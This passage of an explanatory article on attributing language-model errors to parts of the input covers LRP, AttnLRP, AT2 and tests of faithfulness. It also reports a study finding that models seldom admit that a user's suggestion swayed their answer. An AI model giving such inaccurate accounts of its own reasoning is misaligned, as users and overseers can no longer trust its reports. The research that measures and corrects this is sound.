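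In a linear layer, each unit j has a value zⱼ, which is the sum of contributions zᵢwᵢⱼ from units in the layer before. LRP divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ] × Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has the value 4, made up of 5 from one input and −1 from another, and its relevance is 2. The first input then gets 5/4 × 2 = 2.5 and the second gets −1/4 × 2 = −0.5. An input that lowered the unit's value, like the second one here, gets negative relevance. Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

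Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, also contain steps that this rule doesn't cover. The most important is attention. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier token. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the head copies from each token. The head then multiplies each weight by that token's "value", which holds the information to copy.

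When such a product receives relevance, LRP must split it between the weight and the value. Arras and colleagues explain that an earlier version of LRP for transformers treated the weights as fixed and gave all the relevance to the values. The resulting scores account for the information a head copied, but not for what made it attend there. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives half the relevance to the value and half to the attention weight, and sends the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and the key. In the museum example, a head may copy "1987" from sentence B because "opened" appears both there and in the answer. The earlier version would credit only the copied information for that step, while AttnLRP would also give some credit to the words that directed the head to sentence B.

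AttnLRP does not conserve relevance exactly at the softmax. The softmax gives every token some weight even if all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. The constant terms in a model's layers absorb some relevance for a similar reason. The scores therefore may not add up exactly to the logit difference.

Passing relevance through billions of connections looks as if it would need special software, but it is close to an ordinary backward pass. To see why, write each unit's relevance as its value times another number g, so that Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. The rule for linear layers then becomes:

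Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ] × zⱼgⱼ = zᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

The last sum is what a normal backward pass computes at a linear layer. The software can therefore pass g back like a gradient and multiply it by the token embeddings at the end, as in gradient × input. Only the other steps need changes:

- An activation function changes a single number in a non-linear way, for example by setting negative values to zero. Here the software uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope.
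- A normalisation step divides by the spread of a set of numbers, and the software treats the spread as a constant.
- At a product, the software halves the gradient. A normal backward pass would send the full relevance to both factors and count it twice.
- At the softmax, the normal gradient stays as it is.

Arras and colleagues prove that this shortcut works for AttnLRP, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar one to find which variables influence each other in time series. According to the abstract of *AttnLRP*, the method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Tan and colleagues relied on this efficiency for their long agent transcripts. They ran one modified backward pass from the logit difference and summed the values for each token to get one signed score per token. Mapping how relevance moves between layers took many more backward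 passes, which they ran in batches, and they simplified the maps by dropping weak connections.

LRP needs the same access as other gradient methods, plus rules that fit the model. LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), a software library from the developers of AttnLRP, has ready-made examples for Llama and other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a more general tool that applies the rules to the record of calculations that standard software already keeps for backward passes, so users wouldn't have to adapt LRP to each new type of model.

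### Learned attention weights

Attention weights can be used as attribution scores without extra computation, since the model already calculates how much each head draws from each token. The obvious method is to average them over all heads. But heads do different jobs, and an average counts a head that tracks punctuation as much as one that looks up facts. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, such averages worked reasonably well for one model and badly for another.

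Their alternative, called AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how much to trust each head. One of their examples is a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the report of the game. Heads in two other layers attended to words that had no obvious connection to the answer. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source as follows:

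score(s) = Σ θ(head) × attention(head, s), summed over all heads in all layers

Here attention(head, s) is the total weight that the head gives to the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the statement to explain. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 must learn 1,024 coefficients for it.

To learn AT2's coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and performed 32 random ablations on each, blocking the model's attention to about half the tokens each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted, as closely as possible, how the ablations changed the probability of the response. AT2 therefore approximates ablation with little computation per prompt. Training takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes, but the coefficients then work for new prompts without further ablations. Training on a general set of instructions and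 answers worked about as well as training on examples from the task itself.

After training, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software didn't save the attention weights and has to recompute them. A backward pass takes about eight times as long as AT2. ContextCite with 32 ablations would take 64,000 forward passes to score 2,000 answers of similar length, so AT2 saves compute overall only if someone scores more answers than that from the same model. A different model needs new coefficients.

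AT2 has a more basic limitation for tracing errors, because its formula gives every candidate for the next token the same scores. When the model has written "The museum opened in", it has computed its attention weights but not yet chosen a year, so the weights are the same whether one wants to explain "1987" or "1962". The difference between the two tokens' scores is therefore zero for every source. AT2 can show that the model drew on sentences A and B when choosing the year, but not which sentence pushed the model towards which date. It is better suited to narrowing down a long context than to answering the contrastive question.

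### Asking the model what misled it

Current models do poorly when asked which part of the input led to their answer. Asking is still much easier than computing attribution scores, since it needs no special access and takes almost no compute.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", where X was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The models had to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on, or "none".

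To find out whether an answer depended on the suggestion, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one rerun. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer again in at least three reruns, or had not followed the suggestion to begin with. They left out cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two reruns.

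The reports were measured by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model names a suggestion that was influential and how often it avoids naming one that wasn't. A model that always says "none" or guesses at random scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10%, and GPT-6.1-sol named 17%. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its reports did little to distinguish the two. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, naming 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. The results depended on where the information came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.96 when the researchers put an answer key in its system prompt (the instructions an application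 gives a model before the user's message). That figure is based on only 40 influential cases.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem for the three smaller open models on which Zhou and colleagues tried them. When told to name only information without which the answer would have been different, Qwen3-8B improved slightly but still named only about a fifth of influential suggestions, and the other two models did not improve.

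Training helped much more. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, changes only the last line of a model's existing answers to state what the reruns showed, then trains the model on the corrected answers. On a test set of 105 questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the trained models scored 0.79–0.81. Training Qwen3-8B to report the influence in its reasoning, which users often don't see, brought the reasoning to 0.74 but left the final line at 0.50.

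The improvement did not carry over to every kind of information. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy about tool output from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to name only suggestions. Even after training on four kinds of information, its accuracy about notes in the system prompt barely changed. When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, as the museum prompt arguably does, the three models tested scored between 0.75 and 0.79.

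When an answer is already known to be wrong, a simpler test is to check whether it repeats a wrong suggestion. Models rarely reach the same wrong answer on their own, so blaming the suggestion whenever the two match gave a balanced accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99 for wrong suggestions, compared with 0.85 to 0.99 for CREDIT's reports on the same cases. The trained reports are more useful when the suggestion is right, because the model may then have reached the same answer without it.

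Rerunning the model is better still. A single rerun without the suggestion agreed with the combined verdict of all four reruns at a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because the single rerun was one of the four. Zhou and colleagues point out that reruns also have difficulties. Testing each source takes at least one new answer, testing sources that matter only in combination takes more, and it is hard to remove a tool's output from the middle of an agent's work without changing the task. Even so, a model's own account of what misled it is best used as a hint about which source to remove first.

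### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on access to the model. With only a text interface, the only dependable method is rerunning the model without a suspected source. With access to token probabilities, leave-one-out and ContextCite are also possible, and they are usually the best choice for prompts of up to a few hundred sentences because they directly measure the effect of removing a source.

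For longer inputs, or when individual tokens matter, AttnLRP is the most practical method for an open model. It gives signed scores for the logit difference in one modified backward pass, and one can then check the ten or twenty highest-scoring tokens by removing them. The table shows approximately how much computation it takes to score one existing answer.

| Access | Suitable for | Method | Cost per answer | Main weakness |
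|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A few sources that are easy to remove | Rerunning without each source | One or more new answers per source | Misses effects too small to change the answer |
| Token probabilities | Up to a few dozen sources | Leave-one-out | One forward pass per source | Misses sources that duplicate each other |
| Token probabilities | Dozens to hundreds of sources, of which few matter | ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes | Can't tell whether sources act separately or together |
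| Weights and gradients | A quick look at many tokens | Gradient × input | One forward and one backward pass | Reflects only small changes to the input |
| Weights and gradients | Comparison with a chosen baseline text | Integrated gradients | About 20 to 300 backward passes | Scores depend on the baseline |
| Weights and gradients | Long inputs and signed token scores | AttnLRP | One forward and one modified backward pass | Needs rules that fit the model |
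| Attention weights, plus token probabilities for training | Thousands of answers from one model | AT2 | Under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Can't contrast two candidates for the same token |

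## Testing whether the blamed tokens caused the error

Every attribution method produces a ranking, even when nothing in the prompt caused the error, so a high score is a reason to test a source before acting on it. Testing checks whether the scores are faithful, meaning they match what influenced the model. Looking at the scores isn't enough, because most people would believe a high score for sentence B as the source of "1987", whether or not the model had used that sentence.

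### Removing the top sources

The most direct check is to remove the highest-scoring sources and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this check to compare attribution methods, and call the result the top-k log-probability drop:

top-k drop = log P(response | whole input) − log P(response | input without the k highest-scoring sources)

A larger drop means that the method found sources with more influence on the response. To trace a particular error, one can measure the fall in the logit difference instead. In the museum prompt with k = 1, deleting sentence B lowers this difference by 3.5, from 2.0 to −1.5.

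Deleting almost anything from a prompt changes the probabilities a little, so the drop from removing the blamed tokens needs a baseline. The usual baseline is the drop from removing the same number of sources at random, preferably several times and with sources of similar length. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing three random segments lowered the average log-probability of the response by 0.107, while removing ContextCite's top three lowered it by 0.802 and removing the top three from the paper's own method lowered it by 0.917. In another of the paper's comparisons, random removal lowered it by 0.269 and removing ContextCite's top three lowered it by 0.719. ContextCite's drops are similar in the two comparisons, but the first is more than seven times the random drop and the second is less than three times.

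The test misses neglected sources because their scores are near zero or below, so they never appear among the top k. The drop also depends on the exact wording of the response. If removing sentence B led the model to write "It first opened in 1987" instead, the probability of the original sentence would fall sharply even though the error remained. Measuring the logit difference at the error token avoids this problem, but a fall in that difference doesn't show that the model would write the right year.

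The test can't expose a weakness in leave-one-out when k = 1, because leave-one-out scores each source by the drop that removing it causes. Its top source therefore has the largest drop by definition.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

The top-k drop checks only the sources at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues borrowed from research on training data, checks all the scores together. One removes random sets of sources and, for each set, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. This sum is the predicted effect. One then computes the actual probability of the response and compares the two lists:

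LDS = rank correlation between the predicted effects and the actual probabilities

The rank correlation is 1 if both lists put the ablations in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The leave-one-out scores in the museum example were −1.0 for sentence A, 3.5 for B and 0.1 for C. The table lists the logit difference that these scores predict for each of five sets of sentences. The logit difference replaces the probability here.

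| Sentences kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A and C | −0.9 | −1.5 |

The two orders differ only in the first two rows, and the rank correlation is 0.9.

A high LDS is good evidence that the scores work on average, but someone fixing an error usually wants to remove only one or two sources. When each random ablation keeps each source with probability one half, nearly all ablations of a long prompt remove far more sources than that. Scores can predict the effects of these large removals well and still be wrong about the effect of removing just one source. The test also somewhat favours ContextCite and AT2, since both learn their scores from random ablations.

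Another weakness of the LDS is that, as a rank correlation, it does not measure the size of the effects. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged. This matters most when several sources carry the same information.

### When two sources carry the same information

Suppose that the museum prompt contains two copies of the misleading sentence about the new wing, as often happens when a search returns several pages with the same text. The model gives these results:

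| Copies in the prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.0 |
| Either one | 1.9 |
| Neither | −1.5 |

Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, so both look harmless. Removing both together gives 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5, which is the whole error.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, share out the joint effect. Imagine adding the sources to the prompt one at a time. The Shapley value of a source is the change it causes when it is added, averaged over every possible order:

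Shapley value(i) = average over all orders of [Δℓ(earlier sources and i) − Δℓ(earlier sources)]

The two copies can go in in only two orders. If the first copy goes in before the second, it raises the difference from −1.5 to 1.9, a change of 3.4. If it goes in after the second, it raises the difference from 1.9 to 2.0, a change of 0.1. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 1.75. The other copy gets the same value, so the two add up to 3.5. Shapley values always add up to the output with all the sources minus the output with none.

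For two sources, ContextCite's random subsets approximate the same averages as Shapley values. With more sources, the two methods weight the subsets differently. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset, which is more than a million runs for 20 sources, so practical methods estimate them from a sample of subsets.

Neither of the standard tests reliably catches leave-one-out's mistake. Suppose the prompt also contains a sentence about the museum's architect, and deleting it lowers the logit difference by 0.3. Leave-one-out would rank this sentence first and one of the copies second. Removing these two would lower the difference by perhaps 0.4, which might still beat a random pair, and the result wouldn't show that removing both copies lowers it by 3.5. The LDS can miss the mistake completely. If the two copies are the only sources, leave-one-out predicts 0.2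 with both, 0.1 with either and 0 with neither. This order is correct, so the LDS is a perfect 1, although the scores explain only 0.2 of the 3.5.

The practical remedy is to look for sources that repeat a suspected one and delete them all together. It also helps to run the opposite test, which keeps the top sources and removes the rest. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, combine the two tests. They first compute the gain from the context, which is the model's accuracy with the full context minus its accuracy with none. They then compute:

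utility = (accuracy with only the top sources − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top sources) / gain

High utility means the top sources are sufficient, and high removal impact means they are necessary. A duplicated source has high utility but low removal impact, because one copy is enough and removing it leaves the other. To apply this to an error, one would measure how often the mistake occurs instead of how often the answer is right.

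In Trinh and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B, the segment that the TokenShapley method ranked highest had a utility of 0.46 but a removal impact of only 0.06, which fits the pattern of duplication. However, the figures look noisy. For the TracLLM method, the removal impact fell from 0.75 for the top segment to 0.38 for the top three, although removing more evidence should normally do more damage.

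The second copy can also be in the model's memory. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page saying that df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library. A model that learned this in training will give the same answer without the page, so a method based on removal gives the page a low score even though it supports the answer. They trained models on some of the documents and compared each method's ranking before and after. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical rankings.

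Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the documents contain the same knowledge in both cases. But the low score correctly predicts that deleting the page will make little difference, which helps someone trying to repair the answer. A low score doesn't mean the page is irrelevant. When all the scores are low, asking the question with no context is a useful check. If the model gives the same wrong answer, it can produce that answer from training alone, and deleting sources probably won't help.

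### Inputs unlike the training data

These tests all rely on the assumption that removing part of the input shows what that part did. But the model's output may also change because the removal damages the text, which can make it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often this happens. They took sentences from film reviews and removed or replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had ranked highest. They counted the resulting text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the results for a version of Gemma-2b trained to follow general instructions. Each range covers three attribution methods.

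| Treatment of the top tokens | Out-of-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Replace with a placeholder | 93.3% to 99.8% |
| Block the model's attention to them | 62.6% to 80.9% |
| Delete | 19.9% to 81.4% |
| Rewrite with another language model | 1.3% to 10.9% |

Blocking attention, as AT2's training does, was often no better than deletion. A second version of Gemma-2b, trained specifically to classify reviews, was much less sensitive, and no treatment pushed more than 2.3% of its inputs over the limit. The results for the general version are more relevant to chatbots, but they come from single sentences that had lost up to half their tokens. Deleting one complete sentence from a long prompt should do much less damage.

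Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose replacing the blamed tokens with natural text that points to a different answer, which is known as a counterfactual. Their test works as follows:

1. The model classifies a text, for example as a positive review.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the model's second choice.
3. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the top 10% of tokens so that the text fits the second choice.
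4. If the classification doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%.

The better the attribution method, the fewer tokens the editor should need to change. For the version of Gemma-2b trained on film reviews, the editor had to rewrite an average of 33.5% of the tokens when guided by gradient norm and 44.6% when choosing at random. Integrated gradients did no better than random, at 45.7%, although the researchers averaged the gradient at only five points along the path, which may be too few. For the general version, the advantage over random choice was smaller. The editor had to rewrite 41.4% of the tokens with gradient norm, 40.8% with single-token removal and 44.8% with random choice. When this version sorted news articles into four topics, no method consistently beat random choice.

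The results are harder to interpret because the editor can make even a poor ranking look useful. For example, it can turn a positive review negative by replacing a word that had no influence on the original classification with "terrible". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. They tested only classification.

The idea is easier to apply to a single wrong answer, because one can write the counterfactual by hand. Changing "1987" to "1990" in sentence B leaves a normal sentence. If the model now answers "1990", it almost certainly took the year from sentence B. If it still answers "1987", it got the year from somewhere else, such as another copy in the prompt or its training. This test gives clearer evidence than deletion and requires only a text interface.

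### Finding a needle in a haystack

Testing is easier when we know in advance which tokens matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues created such a case in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), where "saliency" is another name for input attribution scores. They hid a made-up fact, such as the password to a place called Hagazin, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed scores for the password in the answer. Only the hidden message, the question and the general instructions at the start should have mattered. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on these parts.

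They tested seven existing methods and give exact figures for six. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimization (proposed) | 45.3% | 15.4% |

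Every existing method gave most of the score to irrelevant text, and that share grew as the input got longer. Much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and "is" and to the breaks between sentences.

The hit ratio overstates the decline with length for someone who mainly wants to find the most important tokens. In a long input, thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant tokens can add up to a large total even if the relevant tokens rank near the top. AT2 gave the average relevant token about three times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about eight times the score at 10,000, so the contrast improved by this measure. Gradient norm did poorly by both measures, giving the average relevant token about 1.5 times the score of the average irrelevant one at both lengths.

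Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings contain useful information. They deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-8B questions about the documents. It answered 46.3% correctly when they used AT2's scores, compared with 5.3% when they used a baseline that scores all tokens equally. When they used AT2's scores to delete only 10% of the tokens, it answered 59.4% correctly.

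The method they propose, attention bias optimization (ABO), gives each input token an adjustable number, α, that increases or reduces the attention the model pays to it in every layer. An optimizer then looks for the values that minimise:

−log P(target token | input, α) + λ × [sum of σ(α) over all tokens]

The first part rewards α values that make the target token more likely. In the second part, σ maps each α to a number between 0 and 1, and the sum penalizes extra attention, so only useful tokens should end up with high values. Each token's score is its final α.

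ABO had the highest hit ratio in all these tests, but it still gave more than half the score to irrelevant text. It needs a separate optimization for each answer, and its results vary between runs. It also measures something slightly different from the other methods. A high α shows that more attention to a token would make the target more likely, but the token may not have contributed to the original output. This could make ABO better at finding a neglected source when the right answer is the target.

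### Finding the example that settles a rule

The password test requires the model only to copy a word. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution can find the evidence when a model has to work out a rule. In one task, the prompt gives examples such as "a a → a a a a" and "n n → n n n n", which fit both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. Another example, "t t t → t t t t t", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to a new case, and the deciding example should get the highest attribution score.

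They tested six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that only required looking up a value. They trained the models on the tasks, then kept only the cases the models got right. With ten examples in the prompt, a random ranking would put the deciding example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

Removing each example in turn was generally the best method. With Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the deciding example in the top two in 93.1% of cases on the task about adding or doubling, but in only 52.5% to 59.0% of cases on the other four rule-finding tasks. The gradient norm usually did better than more elaborate gradient methods, and integrated gradients was the worst gradient method on all six tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to integrated gradients because it was the only one of these methods that Ye and colleagues didn't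 apply to the difference between the right and wrong answers.

Removal failed so often because the models defaulted to one rule. In one task, the model had to choose either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the deciding example, Gemma-2-2B got 98.0% of cases right when the correct rule was position, and 0.5% when it was the odd letter out. The model evidently used the position rule unless an example showed otherwise. When position was the correct rule, removing the deciding example changed almost nothing, just as removing one of two copies does. The low score this gives the example may be right, because the model would have given the same answer without it, although Ye and colleagues treat the result as a failure of attribution.

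In this study, the gradient methods' accuracy with Gemma-2-2B stayed about the same or improved as the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples, even though the chance of guessing correctly fell tenfold. This seems to contradict the password test, but Ye and colleagues checked which whole example ranked highest, while the hit ratio measures the share of the total score. The gradient methods were worse at explaining larger models.

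Reasoning caused more trouble for attribution than length did. Ye and colleagues let a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reason step by step on the task about adding or doubling, then used attribution to explain its final answer. Removal put 82.1% of the total score on the model's own reasoning and ranked the deciding example in the top two only 17.4% of the time, slightly less than chance. The gradient norm ranked it there 37.6% of the time. This further supports explaining the step where the reasoning first went wrong.

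Both stress tests used only correct answers, so they test whether a method can find evidence that a model used successfully. Passing them is some reason to trust the method on errors, but the evidence behind a mistake may be spread across more of the input.

### What scores can't prove

The failures so far might seem to call for a better attribution method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods, some questions have no reliable answer in the scores. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

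- Completeness: as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baselines).
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients is also linear, and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, is both complete and linear. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or leave-one-out, because neither is complete. It doesn't strictly cover AttnLRP either, because AttnLRP conserves its total only approximately and uses no baseline. Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable.

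The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed near its present value. For example, would the output rise or fall if the feature increased? The person has a rule that turns the scores into a verdict. Its sensitivity is the probability that it says "fall" when the output would fall, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't say "fall" when the output would rise, both for the model on which the rule does worst. Then, for any rule based on complete and linear scores:

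specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. No rule can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose each model has a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 3, and outputs 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline), so it is 2 for both models, whatever happens in between. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 2, while the other's rises to 4 and is falling when it reaches 2. A slight increase in x would then raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always construct such pairs, for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, by changing what the model does further away.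 The construction needs only piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

Like ContextCite's weights, the Shapley values of the two copies of the misleading sentence could still be 1.75 each if the error needed both copies, so they don't show whether deleting one copy would be enough.

The theorem is about the worst case, so scores may still be informative for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, with ten neural networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing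 on images. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments don't show how often scores mislead people debugging a prompt.

The theorem limits what one can infer from scores alone, so it doesn't apply to changing the input and running the model again. Deleting one copy of the sentence and computing the new logit difference takes one forward pass and shows directly whether the deletion removes the preference for "1987". Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model as many times as needed to answer it.

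The drawback is that each test measures the effect of only one particular edit. Replacing "1987" with "1990" may have a different effect from deleting the sentence, and a long prompt allows too many edits to try them all. Attribution scores help in choosing which few to try. The test should then use the edit that the person intends to make, applied to every copy of the suspect source.

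## What attribution shows about real failures

For each usable pair of error token and contrast token, Tan and colleagues scored the input with AttnLRP and tried to identify the cause of the failure from the scores. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, they found a cause in most of these cases using the input scores alone. On MATH, they could not explain many failures even after tracing the scores through the model's layers.

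### Reading a signed map

An attribution map is the input text with each token coloured by its score. Red tokens have positive scores and favour the error token, and blue tokens have negative scores and favour the contrast token.

The tokens that mark the start of the input or of a chat message need separate treatment. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful, and many heads put the spare weight on the first token. This effect, called an attention sink, can give the start token a very high score even though it carries no information about the question. Tan and colleagues therefore show such tokens in grey and divide the other scores by the largest absolute score among those others.

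Because of this division, the strongest remaining token always has full colour. The map shows only the tokens' relative influence, so a map of weak influences can look as vivid as a map of strong ones. The grey tokens may account for most of the logit difference, so it helps to check how much of it the coloured tokens account for.

A neglected token has almost no colour in an attribution map. One way to find it is to map the same text with a larger model that predicts the right token. If an instruction is dark blue in the larger model's map and pale in the smaller model's, the smaller model probably neglected it.

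### Neglected instructions and distracting words

Tan and colleagues sort the failures they could explain into two patterns, which can occur together: underweighting, where an important token has too little influence, and overweighting, where a misleading or uninformative token has too much.

The main example of underweighting is the travel itinerary. With "and" as the contrast token, the word "commas" in the instruction had a clearly negative score in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

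The instruction not to use commas may have made the small model more likely to use one. In a comparison of attribution methods on this case, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while a plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". If the large score for "commas" was positive, mentioning commas helped to produce one. Across the IFEval failures, instruction words had an average score of zero or above in Qwen3-0.6B. "Underweighting" may therefore cover both instructions that had no effect and instructions that made the error more likely.

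The example of overweighting is the program for listing even digits, in which Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a" without handling the case where a is larger than b. The "(a" in the function's header, "generate_integers(a, b)", had a high positive score in Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B. "Irrelevant" is an odd label for this token, because the program needs the variables named in the header. The token contributed to the error by making the model more likely to copy "(a" where it was wrong. The model should also have taken account of an example in the prompt that put the larger number first.

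Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. For 20 IFEval cases, the split was:

| Pattern | Reasoning mode off (20 cases) | Reasoning mode on (19 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Underweighting only | 70% | 58% |
| Overweighting only | 5% | 10.5% |
| Both | 25% | 31.5% |

Overweighting was more common on EvalPlus and GAIA2, where it usually occurred alongside underweighting. The rate of underweighting was high on IFEval partly because every failure on that benchmark breaks an explicit instruction that should have counted for more.

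### How reliable the labels are

These patterns are human judgements. The two annotators first labelled the cases independently and often disagreed. They then discussed their definitions and measured their agreement again. The table shows how often they agreed, with the number of cases in brackets.

| | IFEval | EvalPlus | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cause was visible, before discussion | 71.4% (21) | 47.4% (19) | 50.0% (16) |
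| Which pattern it followed, before discussion | 38.9% (18) | 58.3% (12) | 40.0% (5) |
| Where the cause was visible, after discussion | – | 88.2% (34) | – |
| Which pattern it followed, after discussion | – | 83.3% (24) | – |

Initial agreement on IFEval patterns was only 38.9%, well below the roughly 56% expected if two people assigned the three labels at random in the final proportions of 70%, 5% and 25%. The later figures are much better, but they cover only EvalPlus, so they don't show how reliable the IFEval split is. They also don't prove that the annotators identified the real causes, only that they came to apply the same definitions.

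The samples are also small. The 70% figure represents 14 of 20 cases, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Outsiders can't easily recheck the labels because the study's code repository, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, includes no data, traces or prompts.

### Do successful answers look different?

A pattern found in failures explains little if it is just as common in successes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. When the model always chose its most likely token, it used the forbidden word in 624 cases. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of these failures, but also in 93% of its successes. The first version of the paper lacked the comparison with successes, which Rana added in a correction.

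Probabilities separated failures from successes better than attention did. The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so naming a word can make it more likely, though it usually doesn't. Among prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the instruction lowered that probability by 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from how Rana defined failure, since a forbidden word can only appear if its probability stays fairly high.

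This result comes from a much larger sample and supports the finding that neglected instructions cause many failures. It also suggests that the model may process an instruction and still fail to follow it. In Rana's tests, failures and successes diverged only in about the last six of the model's 28 layers. Replacing the internal state in these layers with the state from a run without the instruction changed the forbidden word's probability, but doing the same in the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

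Tan and colleagues did not report how often successful answers from the same model also had weak scores on the instruction. Their comparison with larger models partly makes up for this, but a larger model differs in many other ways.

Two other groups studied attention to instructions and reached opposite results. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 14 models followed fewer IFEval instructions when told to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and the models' errors included commas in tasks that forbade them. After reasoning, the models attended less to the words of the instruction while writing the answer, which agrees with the underweighting account.

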